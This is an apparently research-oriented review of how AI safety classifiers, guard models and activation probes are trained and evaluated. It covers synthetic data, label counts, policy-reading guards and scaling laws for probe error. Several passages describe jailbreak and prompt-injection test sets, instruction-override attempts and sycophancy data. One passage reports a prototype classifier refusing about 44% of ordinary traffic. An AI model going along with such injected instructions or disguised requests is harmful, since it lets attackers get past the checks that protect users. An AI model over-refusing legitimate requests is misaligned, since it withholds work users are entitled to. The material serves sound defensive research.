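The two groups of harmless examples prevent different mistakes. Boundary examples train the guard to allow requests such as a nurse's question about overdoses, while ordinary text keeps it from flagging everyday requests just because they have an aggressive tone or odd formatting.

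### Why harmless examples help to catch harm

Sharma and colleagues tested the value of the harmless constitution by removing the examples generated from it while keeping the pool of ordinary conversations. They measured robustness as the share of harmful examples caught at a fixed false-positive rate. Including the harmless-constitution examples improved robustness by more than 40%.

The effect comes from the threshold. A classifier that has seen chemistry mostly in harmful examples gives innocent chemistry questions high scores. To keep false alarms within the limit, the team has to raise the threshold, so the classifier misses more harmful requests. Training on innocent chemistry questions lowers their scores, so the team can use a lower threshold.

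The team also found that removing any one of the three harmless parts hurt performance, especially for the output classifier. No single part was the most important for both classifiers. Even examples unrelated to chemistry helped to show where the policy ends.

Anthropic's results with its prototype fit this finding. The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. An improved method, applied to the same policy, reduced this to about 1.74%. The new method used a much larger harmless constitution, but it also used new thresholds, more training data and more kinds of rewriting, so the whole reduction can't be attributed to the harmless examples alone.

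### More examples or more kinds of example

Sharma and colleagues also trained classifiers on subsets of the data, and larger subsets gave substantially better robustness. In another experiment, they increased the number of ways they rewrote each example, and robustness generally rose again. They ran this second experiment with a quarter of the full training text, so variety seems to help even when the amount of data doesn't grow. The first experiment can't isolate the effect of volume, because a small subset also contains fewer rare topics and combinations of disguises. They report both results as curves without exact figures, so it's hard to say which change helped more.

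Extra examples can also hurt a classifier. Anthropic left the automatically written attacks (step 4) out of the training data for its chemical-weapons classifiers because the supposedly harmless examples from that step were too similar to the forbidden content and made the data noisier. Sharma and colleagues also warn that low-quality attacks can make a classifier worse, and recommend checking that each attack draws a harmful reply from a model without safeguards.

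HaloGuard 1.0 does not test the effect of dataset size or of its rewriting methods. On average, its smaller model outperformed guards up to 30 times its size, but the paper introduced the constitution, the twins, the translations and the large number of records together, so any of them could explain the result.

Among finished guards, the one trained on more examples does not always score higher. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for models that reason before they answer, compares two guards built from the same eight-billion-parameter model. YuFeng-XGuard, trained on 2.80 million examples, consistently beat Qwen3Guard, trained on 1.19 million. *TRACE* treats this result as only suggestive, because the guards may also differ in label quality and training details. On the 17 benchmarks in *DT-Guard*, Qwen3Guard scores higher, averaging 0.858 to YuFeng-XGuard's 0.845. The DT-Guard model, with half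 the parameters and fewer training examples than either, scores higher than both.

Retraining the same classifier on different amounts of data is a fairer test. *ForeSight* (2026) did this with a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of a pool drawn from five datasets. Going from a quarter of the pool to all of it raised F1 by 15 points for one method, 6 for another and 2 for a third. A fourth method, based on the text encoder RoBERTa, scored exactly 49.84 every time, probably because it wasn't learning from the data and gave every example the same label.

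Richer labels sometimes help more than extra examples. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), which covers guards for images and text, replaced safe-or-unsafe labels with five grades of severity, and average F1 rose from about 68 to 78. Performance also rose with the amount of training data, but it levelled off between half the dataset and all of it. Together with GuardReasoner's result, this suggests that a team with many examples labelled only safe or unsafe may gain more by adding detail to those labels than by collecting more examples.

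Even a million records may not provide the broad coverage that is the reason for collecting so many. In HaloGuard 1.0's multilingual evaluation, the smaller model wrongly flagged 22% of harmless prompts in English and about the same share in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The rate was 69% in Indic languages and 63% in Southeast Asian languages. The team attributes these higher rates to thin coverage, and notes that harmful prompts make up only 29% and 30% of the records in those two groups, compared with 45% in English.

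The dataset's composition doesn't support that explanation very well. The harmful share was even lower in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, at 25%. The average Indic language also had about as many records as the average language in the European group, where the guard wrongly flagged only 16% of harmless prompts. Poor translations, or a base model that is weaker in Indic languages, could produce the same pattern. If either is the cause, more records of the same kind would do little to help.

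### Whether synthetic examples repeat their generator's habits

A common objection to synthetic data is that a language model tends to write in the same few ways, so a classifier could learn to recognise the generator's style of harmful request and miss requests from real people. HaloGuard 1.0 acknowledges that generated prompts are usually too tidy and too explicit. Its generator therefore imitates the length, tone and vocabulary of existing prompts, and gives both prompts in a twin pair the same style. It also aims for a shorter length than is wanted, because language models tend to write more than asked.

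However, many of the prompts it imitates are themselves synthetic. The external sources total about 161,000 records. Almost 50,000 come from WildGuard's training set, which was mostly written by language models, and fewer than 11,000 come from the two collections of messages that real users sent to chatbots.

HaloGuard's benchmark scores don't settle the question either. Four of the seven benchmarks come from datasets whose training portions supplied prompts for the generator to imitate. The smaller model had its biggest leads over the best rival guard on two of these, ToxicChat and WildGuard, at 7 to 8 points of F1. Its lead was under 3 points on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, which was not among the sources. It still led there, so it has learnt more than the style of its sources, but the average probably overstates how well it would do on unfamiliar text.

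Checks on the generated text worked least well in the languages that most needed them. One model's translations into Yoruba were so repetitive that the team had to add a filter. For Amharic, an automatic checker rejected 29 of 30 translations of harmful prompts that manual review found accurate. The team then switched the checker off for several African languages and relied on simpler filters for refusals and repetition.

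*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande and Giyahchi, 2026) measured how variety in generated examples affects the classifier that learns from them. Activation steering pushes a model's internal activations towards a chosen trait, so that it produces more text with that trait. Deshpande and Giyahchi replaced the harmful examples in existing training data with steered ones. The best steered data beat data from ordinary prompting on three of four traits, but only 41 of the 136 settings they tried beat prompting. Stronger steering made the text less varied, and the useful settings kept it on target, coherent and diverse.

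The small rise in refusals on Anthropic's 5,000 real conversations shows that classifiers trained mostly on synthetic text can work without refusing many more ordinary requests. The same classifiers did worse on specialist questions, wrongly flagging 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level set, compared with 1.5% of those in a general knowledge test. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's limited ability, since larger ones did better. Coverage may also play a part, because much of the harmless constitution deals with household, school and industrial chemistry. These tests also provide little evidence about missed harm, because the team measured it with disguised requests it had constructed itself.

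*Libra* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of synthetic and collected data. The team built a guard model for Chinese. For the first dataset, a language model wrote harmful questions that varied by behaviour, task, country and event, and the team removed near-duplicates. Other models wrote replies, and two models labelled them. The team kept only the replies on which both agreed, which left about 240,000 examples. A second set of about 18,000 used questions from an existing Chinese collection and replies on which the two models had disagreed, and GPT-4o supplied the final label. The table shows accuracy on three groups of test questions.

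| Training data | From the existing collection | Written by models | Translated from English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 collected | 85.0% | 77.0% | 88.5% |
| 240,000 synthetic | 85.1% | 78.9% | 89.9% |
| Both, mixed together | 85.5% | 79.1% | 90.2% |
| Synthetic first, then collected | 85.3% | 83.0% | 91.1% |

On questions from the existing collection, the 240,000 synthetic examples did no better than the 18,000 collected ones, and combining them added almost nothing. The smaller set had two advantages, because its questions came from the same collection as the test and its labeller, GPT-4o, was the stronger one. Training on both sets in sequence improved results most on questions written by models, which is consistent with the objection. But it also improved results by almost 3 points on the translated questions, so some of what the guard learned from the synthetic data carried over to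 text from another source.

Chen and colleagues also varied the size of each set. Accuracy rose from 83.5% to 86.5% as they added synthetic data, but each further gain required multiplying the number of examples. The synthetic data helped most when collected examples were scarce. With the smallest sample of collected questions, a guard first trained on synthetic data reached 82.5%, compared with 67.5% for one that was not.

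## The view that a written policy can replace most labels

Both views so far assume that a classifier must learn its policy from examples, even when a language model generates those examples from a written constitution. The third view is that a capable model can read the policy each time it classifies something, so a team needs labels mainly to check its decisions. For example, Llama Guard's rule about linking to health resources takes one sentence to write, but a classifier that isn't given that sentence needs enough labelled replies, with and without links, to rule out other explanations for the labels.

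### How a model classifies from a policy

OpenAI released its two gpt-oss-safeguard models, with roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, in October 2025. A developer supplies a policy and the text to classify, and the model writes its reasoning and then a verdict. To change the rules, the developer edits the policy. OpenAI's example is a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating. The developer can read the reasoning to see how the model reached its verdict. However, OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain invented content and may not reflect the policy in the prompt.

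The model has to keep the policy separate from the text it is judging, because that text may contain its own instructions. The benchmark *SafePyramid* (2026) gives gpt-oss-safeguard the policy as a developer message and the conversation as a user message. OpenAI trained the models to follow the developer when the two conflict, but they don't always do so. On tests with user messages designed to elicit a phrase the developer had forbidden, the larger model passed 79%, compared with 91% for the model it was built from. OpenAI ran these tests in ordinary chat, so the figures may not apply to classification. General-purpose models may need more help keeping the policy and the conversation separate. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) describes the classification task to them twice, once with the policy and once with the conversation.

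Guards with categories fixed in training differ in how far a developer can change those categories. WildGuard never receives a policy. Llama Guard 4 has its own list of harms, but a developer can replace the list in the prompt, as *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) did with the rules of the social network Bluesky. Shieldstral's developers trained it to work with policies that change. The same study ran Shieldstral ten times on each post, each time with the full policy and a question about one of Bluesky's ten harm labels.

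Policy-reading models still learn from labels, but the labels come from the model's developer. OpenAI first trained Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which gpt-oss-safeguard is modelled, by rewarding it for matching experts' judgments about whether content broke a policy. OpenAI doesn't say how many judgments this took. The hope is that training a model once to apply policies will spare users from collecting their own labels.

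### OpenAI's results

OpenAI tested the models in three ways. In the first, a model received several policies at once and scored a point only if it gave the right verdict under all of them. The other two tests used OpenAI's 2022 moderation set and ToxicChat, both public benchmarks. The table includes gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general model.

| Model | Right under all policies | 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
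|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before this training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, before this training | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The first column understates how accurate the models are on each policy. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but if there were five and errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would be right on all five only 47% of the time. Training models to apply policies added 12 to 14 points on this test, far more than increasing model size did.

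OpenAI's tables don't include a fine-tuned classifier. A rough comparison is possible with *Safety Through Reasoning*, an NVIDIA study in which Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on WildGuard's training set. The model scored 72.4% on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set and 71.7% on ToxicChat, 8 to 10 points below gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. But it is a smaller model, and it was trained on labels made under a different policy, whereas OpenAI used its own policies on its own moderation set. The comparison suggests that giving a model the relevant policy works better than training it on labels made under a different one. It doesn't show that a written policy can replace labels made under the same policy.

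The stronger claim conflicts with OpenAI's finding that tens of thousands of good labels can still produce a better classifier. The company says training one may be worth the effort for "more complex risks". It recommends gpt-oss-safeguard when harms are changing, a developer has too few examples, explanations matter more than speed, or the domain is too nuanced for small classifiers. It is hard to tell a nuanced domain from a complex risk, and OpenAI publishes no scores that would help a developer choose between the two approaches.

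OpenAI does not appear to have released a successor to gpt-oss-safeguard. Its main addition in 2026 was a set of ready-written policies for protecting teenagers. It also still builds classifiers for single harms. In November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for one that detects images of child sexual abuse. This is only weak evidence against the third view, because gpt-oss-safeguard can't read images.

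### What happens when the policy changes

Sreedhar and colleagues also tested guards on two benchmarks with policies absent from the guards' training. DynaGuardrail covers general safety, attempts to override a chatbot's instructions, and bans on financial and tax advice. CoSA has policies for settings where the usual rules don't apply, such as a game that allows slurs or a film project that allows graphic descriptions. All scores are F1.

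| Guard | Ordinary safety tests | DynaGuardrail | CoSA | Both custom sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.832 | 0.604 | 0.755 | 0.688 |
| Llama 8B, no fine-tuning | 0.774 | 0.746 | 0.822 | 0.788 |
| Llama 8B, WildGuard's data, labels only | 0.832 | 0.871 | 0.818 | 0.845 |
| Llama 8B, same data with reasoning | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.878 |
| Llama 8B, 5,000 examples with reasoning | 0.842 | 0.879 | 0.862 | 0.871 |

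WildGuard did worse on the custom policies than a model with no safety fine-tuning. Its low score probably has more to do with never receiving the policy than with being trained on one fixed taxonomy. The Llama model in the third row was trained on the same data but had the current policy in its prompt, and it beat the untuned model by almost 6 points. WildGuard also started from a different base model.

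The gain from fine-tuning came entirely from DynaGuardrail, which Sreedhar and colleagues say overlaps with the training taxonomy. On CoSA, whose policies can contradict that taxonomy, fine-tuning on labels alone made no real difference. Fine-tuning seems to help mainly with policies that resemble the one used in training.

Reasoning helped with the conflicting policies. For each training example, DeepSeek-R1 received the taxonomy, the conversation and the correct label, and wrote an explanation connecting them. Training on these explanations raised the CoSA score by 6 points. The benefit may depend on the base model. When the team repeated the experiment with a four-billion-parameter Gemma model, reasoning raised the combined score only from 0.831 to 0.834.

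The team also trained on 1,080 conversations, each with its own instructions about which topics the chatbot could discuss. Adding these to the 5,000 safety examples raised the combined score from 0.871 to 0.893. A model can't do well on these conversations by memorising a single policy, because the rules vary from one conversation to the next.

For images, guards trained on fixed categories have done worse. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) tested models under five policies. An untuned seven-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 48.7 overall, while QwenGuard-7B scored 32.8 and Llama Guard 22.7. Llama Guard scored 100 under one policy and 0 under three others. The paper's own guard, built to adapt to new policies, scored 49.4, barely above the untuned model.

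*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests more strictly whether a guard uses its policy. It shows the guard the same image under two policies that require opposite verdicts, and gives credit only if both verdicts are right. A guard that ignores the policy gets only one verdict right in each pair, so it scores zero.

### New image categories from written examples

In *SafeVision*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether an image guard could learn new categories from text alone. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on about 525,000 images in ten categories, with six questions about each image. One question left the correct category out of the policy, and the right response was to decline to answer, which taught the model to rely on the policy it was given. In a trial with 2,000 images, the six questions together produced 80% accuracy, compared with 63% for a single question that asked the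 model to apply the policy.

They then gave the model definitions of eight categories that were not on its list (alcohol, blood, bullying, cocaine, fire, guns, gambling and cults). Each prompt also included four demonstrations, which were written descriptions of imaginary images with the correct verdict and a reason, so nobody had to find or label a harmful image. SafeVision did about as well as two larger general models, GPT-4o and a 26-billion-parameter InternVL model, and much better than the guard models LLaVAGuard and Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard 3 was at a disadvantage because it can't use demonstrations.

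SafeVision's performance generally rose with up to four demonstrations and fell as Xu and colleagues increased the number to ten, while the two general models stayed steady. Xu and colleagues suggest that the extra examples drew the model's attention away from the category itself. A two-billion-parameter version did poorly throughout because it kept using its ten original categories even when the prompt defined others.

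The eight new categories also overlapped with the original ten, whose definitions already mention alcohol, drugs, guns, bullying and fires. For these, the test shows that SafeVision can apply a narrower rule to a familiar kind of image. Gambling and cults are better tests of whether it can recognise an unfamiliar harm.

### Cost and delay

Reasoning about a policy takes time. In Sreedhar and colleagues' tests, a guard that answered directly took 0.019 seconds per example, and full reasoning added 171% to that time. Limiting the reasoning to one sentence cut the increase to 35% but lowered the score on custom policies from 0.878 to 0.854. At OpenAI, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computation in some recent launches.

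OpenAI uses its reasoning model, Safety Reasoner, on only part of the traffic. For biology and self-harm, small trained classifiers first pick out the messages on the topic, and Safety Reasoner then applies the policy to those. The system can't catch anything the first stage misses. If the small classifier passes on 95% of harmful messages and the reasoner catches 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. The first stage also still needs labels, although labelling whether a message is about biology is easier than labelling whether it breaks a detailed policy.

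A team can also use the large model once to label training data for a small classifier, as Hakimi and colleagues did with GPT-5.2. The policy then replaces human labels, but the classifier still needs a training set.

### Sensitivity to wording

If verdicts depend on a written policy, they may also depend on its wording. SafeVision's results varied with both the number and format of its demonstrations, and more detailed, structured demonstrations worked better.

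A short definition can still be enough for a familiar idea. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general models using one-sentence definitions of rude, intolerant and threatening posts on Bluesky. On rudeness, the models agreed with Bluesky's moderators on 84% to 91% of posts, about as often as human raters agreed with one another. The study used a single prompt template, so it doesn't show how much different wording would have changed the results.

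The balance of errors changed from one definition to another. On posts where all the human raters agreed, the models caught 95% to 98% of rude posts and wrongly flagged 4% to 9% of the others. For intolerance and threats, they wrongly flagged at most about 2% but missed considerably more. The developer of a trained classifier can correct this imbalance by moving the threshold. A model that answers only yes or no has no threshold, so the developer has to reword the policy and check the new version against labelled examples.

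### Boundaries that experts haven't written down

The hardest policies to give a model are those whose limits experts recognise but have never written down. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), which introduced the ready-written policies, acknowledges that even experienced teams often struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules. If the written policy is incomplete, a model will make mistakes even when it follows the policy perfectly.

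Labels can carry some of this unwritten knowledge. Chou and colleagues describe an earlier study by Zhan and colleagues, who fine-tuned small models on comments that moderators of Reddit communities had removed or left up. These models were on average 11.5% more accurate than larger models without such training. The larger models included GPT-4o, which is now old, so the gap may have narrowed.

Defenders of written policies can reply that when labels show where a policy is incomplete, the team can write down the missing rule. Xu and colleagues tried an automated version of this. GPT-4o examined SafeVision's mistakes and revised the policy when a mistake involved content the policy didn't define. Over three rounds, revising only the policy raised accuracy from 53% to 56%. Retraining only the model raised it from 73% to 75%, and doing both raised it from 75% to 80%. In this case, revising the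 policy didn't replace training, but it made training more effective. Experts might write better revisions than GPT-4o did, and a larger model might make more use of them.

OpenAI found that trained classifiers can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard. This may be because the labels contain judgments missing from the written policy, or because the model misapplies clear rules. A second group of experts, who had no part in the original labelling, could label the same examples using the policy to help show which explanation is right. If they disagreed with the original labels as often as the model does, the policy would be the more likely cause.

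## Does accuracy stop improving after a few thousand labels?

The disagreement over dataset size is partly about the shape of the learning curve, which plots a classifier's performance against the number of labelled training examples. If a classifier gets most of its ability from pretraining, the curve should rise steeply over the first few hundred labels and then flatten. If harmful requests vary too much for a small set to cover, the curve should keep rising into the hundreds of thousands of labels. Researchers have found both shapes, and the result depends heavily on what they tested.

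### Guard models that level off

The clearest example of accuracy staying flat as labels increase comes from Sreedhar and colleagues, who also trained their reasoning guard on random samples of WildGuard's training set. They drew four samples at each size up to 5,000 and trained a guard on each. The table shows average F1, and its last column gives the standard deviation of the overall score across the four samples.

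| Training examples | Harmful prompts | Harmful replies | Overall | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.726 | 0.773 | 0.746 | 0.016 |
| 1,000 | 0.779 | 0.780 | 0.780 | 0.003 |
| 2,500 | 0.840 | 0.812 | 0.828 | 0.004 |
| 5,000 | 0.844 | 0.827 | 0.840 | 0.005 |
| Full set | 0.846 | 0.836 | 0.841 | n/a |

The overall score rose by more than 9 points between 500 and 5,000 examples, then by 0.1 points as the training set grew another 17-fold. The guards trained on 500 examples scored slightly worse than the original model, which scored 0.774 before any fine-tuning.

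Most of the early rise seems to come from longer training. Each run made five passes through its examples in batches of 32, so a guard with 500 examples had about 78 weight updates and a guard with 5,000 had about 780. A separate run made 50 passes through a single sample of 500, also about 780 updates. That guard scored 0.828, about 1 point below the guard trained on 5,000 examples. The gap is smaller than the standard deviation between samples of 500.

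This is good evidence for small training sets, although each example included written reasoning, averaging about 300 tokens, as well as a label. The averages also combine tests with different trends. On WildGuard's test of harmful replies, the guard scored 0.716 with 500 examples, 0.777 with 5,000 and 0.785 with the full set. On JailbreakBench, another test of replies, scores fell as the training set grew, from 0.880 to 0.867 to 0.850. Training on a second dataset, Aegis 2.0, gave nearly the same overall results as training on WildGuard's, with 0.841 for 5,000 examples and 0.846 for the full set.

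Accuracy plateaus partly because most of the data is easy. The team ran a trained guard four times on every example in WildGuard's training set, and the guard was right all four times on 85% of them. The team then added extra copies of the examples the guard got right two or three times out of four. Further training on this mixture raised F1 from 0.841 to 0.848.

Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *PSRT*, also found that a few thousand examples were enough, but they were speeding up a guard model that was already trained, which probably takes much less data than training one. GuardReasoner writes a few hundred tokens of reasoning before each verdict. The team replaced that reasoning with a block of 250 artificial tokens, the same for every request, and trained only those tokens. They tried sets of 2,500 to 40,000 examples and saw no significant improvement beyond the first 2,500 or 5,000.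 All of these examples came from the set of about 127,000 on which the GuardReasoner models had already been trained.

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained a guard called LeanGuard from the start on GuardReasoner's data, using only the labels. LeanGuard is a text encoder with 395 million parameters that processes a prompt and reply in one pass. Three small output layers separately predict whether the request is harmful, whether the reply complies with it and whether the reply is harmful. Training minimises the sum of the three cross-entropy losses. The overall score is the average F1 on these three tasks, across 13 public test sets.

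LeanGuard scored 81.43 with a quarter of the 127,465 examples, or about 32,000, and averaged 82.90 over three runs with all of them. Quadrupling the data closed about 8% of the gap to a perfect score. Some of that gain may again come from longer training, because Na's standard schedule made a single pass through the data, so more data also meant more training. A longer schedule on the full set raised the score to 83.37. The curve is fairly flat above 32,000 examples, but that is already far more than a few thousand.

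Na also compared training with and without written reasoning on a Llama model with 1.24 billion parameters. The model scored 81.35 with the reasoning and 81.42 without. This is hard to reconcile with the GuardReasoner team's experiment, in which the smallest model scored only 74.7 after training on the combined data with labels alone. Both studies used the same base model and essentially the same data, so the lower score probably reflects how the GuardReasoner team ran its label-only training. Models can evidently learn more from labels alone than that experiment suggested.

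### Public datasets that are too easy

The guard curves all use public benchmarks, so they could flatten because those benchmarks are too easy to show further progress. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026), a study from the University of Washington and Anthropic, checked for this by training probes on 26 public safety datasets. It also tried a much simpler classifier that uses only the frequencies of single words and pairs of adjacent words.

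On the 14 datasets where the word-based classifier could be scored, its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 1.00. A probe on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 0.90 or more on half of these with 32 labels. With the most labels each dataset allowed, never more than about 32,000, the probe reached at least 0.898 on all 14.

An AUROC of 0.70 is modest, so words alone aren't enough to predict the label well in every dataset. But a curve that starts at 0.90 has little room to rise, and a dataset with 32,000 labels can't show what would happen with 300,000. The 26 datasets include ToxicChat, BeaverTails and OpenAI's moderation set, which supply three of Na's 13 tests.

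The audit only partly explains the guard curves. Wu and Wei trained and tested each probe on the same dataset, whereas guard models usually face tests from several sources. The guards also levelled off at an F1 of about 0.84, well short of a perfect score. Disputed labels in the tests could account for much of that shortfall, and more training data would not remove the part they cause.

### Six harder datasets

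To give accuracy more room to improve, Wu and Wei built six datasets that can each supply a million training labels. All six consist of minimal pairs, so a probe can't do well just by detecting a request's topic or tone.

| Dataset | What both examples share | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | The subject and wording of a factual statement | The answer, such as which branch of the military someone served in |
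| Sycophancy | A chatbot's agreement with a user | Whether the user's claim is false |
| Policy violation | A request, usually with a reply | The policy clause shown with it, which the content does or doesn't break |
| General harm | Most of the words in a request | The words that make the request harmful or harmless |
| Jailbreak | Text intended to get a request past a safeguard | Whether the request inside is harmful |
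| Prompt injection | A document, email or other data that an AI agent reads | Whether the instruction hidden in it is harmful |

The truth statements come from a public database of facts and cover 37 relations, such as birthplaces and political parties. The sycophancy set presents the same facts as claims by a user, in ten styles from a hesitant guess to an appeal to authority. The team kept only facts that a very small Qwen model judged correctly, to make sure that the chatbot was agreeing with claims it should have been able to recognise as false.

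For general harm, Anthropic's Claude model rewrote requests from 31 public red-team sources as a real person might type them, and wrote a harmless twin for each. For example, a question about printing twenty-pound notes at home was paired with one about printing stage money. Half of the pairs differ by no more than seven words. A running tally tracked words that kept appearing on only one side, so that later pairs could use them on the other. This removed only some of the word patterns that separated harmful requests from harmless ones. After a final round of corrections, there were about 523,000 pairs, and "never" appeared only in the harmful request in 7,377 more of them than it appeared only in the harmless one.

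In the jailbreak and prompt-injection sets, the same pairs are disguised. Both requests in a pair get the same disguise and the same refusal from the chatbot, so a probe can't tell them apart by either and has to judge the underlying request.

Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to act as chatbots. The models come from five families and range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each model and dataset, the team used ten training-set sizes between 32 and 1,000,000 labels, repeated each run three times and tested the probes on 36,000 separate examples.

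The study compares two kinds of probe. The last-token probe reads one layer of the model at the last token. The all-layer probe, which Cunningham and colleagues designed at Anthropic, reads every layer at every token and uses the highest smoothed score. On the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the last-token probe has 3,584 weights and the all-layer probe has 100,352.

### Two laws for probe error

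The study measures probe error as E = 1 − AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a perfect probe. Using error makes improvements at high AUROC easier to see. An increase in AUROC from 0.90 to 0.95 looks smaller than one from 0.80 to 0.90, but both halve the error.

The first law describes the floor, which is the error that a probe approaches when it has plenty of labels:

E(N) = A × N^(−α)

Here N is the number of parameters in the monitored model, in billions. A is the floor for a model with one billion parameters, and α determines how quickly the floor falls as models get larger. For the all-layer probe on the truth task with Qwen2.5 models, A = 0.15 and α = 0.22. Doubling the model's size therefore multiplies the floor by 2^(−0.22) = 0.86.

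The second law adds D, the number of training labels:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

With no labels, the fraction at the end equals 1 and the error is 0.5, the same as guessing. As D increases, the fraction shrinks towards 0 and the error approaches the floor. The constant B determines how many labels this takes. When D = B/√N, the fraction is one half, so the probe's error is halfway between 0.5 and the floor. On the truth task, B = 3,400.

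Qwen2.5-7B has 7.62 billion parameters, so its error floor is 0.15 × 7.62^(−0.22), or about 0.096. It should get halfway from its starting error to that floor with 3,400/√7.62 labels, or about 1,230. The law gives an error of 0.32 with 1,000 labels, 0.14 with 10,000 and 0.10 with 100,000. A team that stopped at 5,000 labels would have an error of 0.18, nearly twice the floor.

The law predicts that about 8,000 labels are enough for an error of 0.15, but the probe actually needed 16,000. Its error never fell to 0.10, even with a million labels, although the predicted floor is slightly below that. This particular model does worse than its size suggests. It needed about 2,100 labels to get halfway to its error floor, whereas the 3B model needed 975.

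Across the Qwen2.5 models on this task, the second law is typically off by 0.03 AUROC. Even this small error can make estimates of the labels needed very inaccurate, because where a curve is nearly flat, a small change in the target may change the number of labels required several-fold. The square root is also approximate. When the team fitted the exponent of N instead of fixing it, the best values for different model families on this task ranged from 0.11 to 0.64.

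The first law is more useful for planning. When Wu and Wei fitted it to the smaller models in a family, it predicted the next model's error to within 25% in 72% of cases, compared with 49% when they assumed that the next model would do no better than the one before it.

### How many labels each task needs

The measured curves show this more directly than the law does. The next table gives the number of labels the all-layer probe needed to reach two error levels on Qwen2.5 models of two sizes.

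| Task | 7B, error 0.15 | 7B, error 0.10 | 72B, error 0.15 | 72B, error 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 330 | 920 | 36 | 120 |
| Sycophancy | 1,400 | 3,000 | 440 | 780 |
| Prompt injection | 1,600 | 8,200 | 79 | 1,300 |
| Truth | 16,000 | not reached | 790 | 2,900 |
| Policy violation | 11,000 | 220,000 | 2,800 | 88,000 |
| Jailbreak | 61,000 | not reached | 1,400 | 20,000 |

With 5,000 labels, the smaller model would reach an error of 0.10 on two of the six tasks and the larger model on four. A few thousand labels can therefore be plenty for one task and far too few for another, even with the same model and the same kind of probe.

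Classifiers can need far more labels when harmful requests are disguised. The jailbreak set reuses the general-harm requests in disguised form, yet the 72B model needed 20,000 labels to reach an error of 0.10 on it, compared with 120 on the general-harm set. The 7B model didn't reach that error even with a million labels. Part of the difficulty is that the request is encoded in one out of five test examples, so the words that decide the label don't appear as plain text. The result still supports the argument for large datasets, since disguises are one of the main kinds of variety that builders of these datasets try to cover.

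Policy violation was the hardest task for the largest model (72B), which needed 2,800 labels to reach an error of 0.15 and 31 times as many to reach 0.10. It is also the task most like moderation under a written policy, because the same content can break one clause and comply with another. Wu and Wei suspect that this dataset has noisier labels than the others, since its labels come from a mixture of human votes, listed categories and language-model verdicts. Label noise may therefore partly explain the slow progress, along with the difficulty of the task.

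In most cases, the models did not reach an error of 0.05. The 7B model reached it only on general harm, with 19,000 labels. The 72B model needed 790 labels on general harm, 2,200 on sycophancy and 83,000 on prompt injection, and did not reach it on the other three tasks.

### Curves that flatten slowly

The second law fits general harm poorly, which matters for deciding when to stop labelling. For this task, A = 0.054, α = 0.412 and B = 112, which implies that the 7B model needs about 700 labels to reach an error of 0.05, but the measured number was 19,000.

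Adding one more constant, g, solves most of the problem:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B^g / (B^g + (D√N)^g)

When g = 1, this is the original law, and once labels are plentiful, ten times as many cut the remaining distance to the floor to about a tenth. For general harm, the best fit is g = 0.42, so ten times as many labels cut the distance only to about 38%. With this g and a new B of 53, the formula implies about 16,000 labels for an error of 0.05, much closer to the measurement. Prompt injection has an even lower g, 0.37.

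On tasks like these, the first labels help a lot, and later ones keep helping, but less and less. The 7B model's error on general harm fell to 0.20 with 96 labels, but going from 0.10 to 0.05 took about 18,000 more labels. A chart that stopped at 5,000 labels could easily look flat even though more labels could still remove half of the remaining error. Chen and colleagues' guard for Chinese followed the same pattern when they added synthetic data.

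An apparent plateau is therefore an unreliable reason to stop collecting labels. Wu and Wei tested this with 45 cases in which a team wants to lower its probe's error and can either add labels or switch to the next larger model. They compared the options by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of labels, with a lower product being better. Adding labels until the curve flattens and then switching to a larger model led to the better option in 26 cases, while using the two laws led to it in 33.

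This definition of cost covers only the computation needed to process the training examples. Labels written by experts may cost far more. Many teams also cannot choose the model, because a probe has to read the activations of whichever model the company has deployed.

### How the underlying model changes the curve

Pretraining lowers the number of labels a probe needs. Some of the most direct evidence comes from Wu and Wei, who trained last-token probes on versions of OLMo-3 7B saved at different stages of pretraining. On the truth task, a million labels did not make up for missing pretraining, since the error was still 0.286 for an early version, compared with 0.111 for the finished base model.

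The number of labels needed also depends on the model family. At eight billion parameters, an all-layer probe on the truth task would need about 1,200 labels to get halfway to its floor in the Qwen2.5 family, but only about 140 in the newer Qwen3.5 family. Label requirements measured on one generation of models may soon be out of date.

Probes on larger models need fewer labels, even though they have more weights to train. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, the all-layer probe grows from 21,504 to 655,360 weights, while the number of labels needed to cover half the distance falls from about 8,200 to 240. Larger models seem to represent the relevant distinction clearly enough that a probe can learn it from far fewer examples than it has weights.

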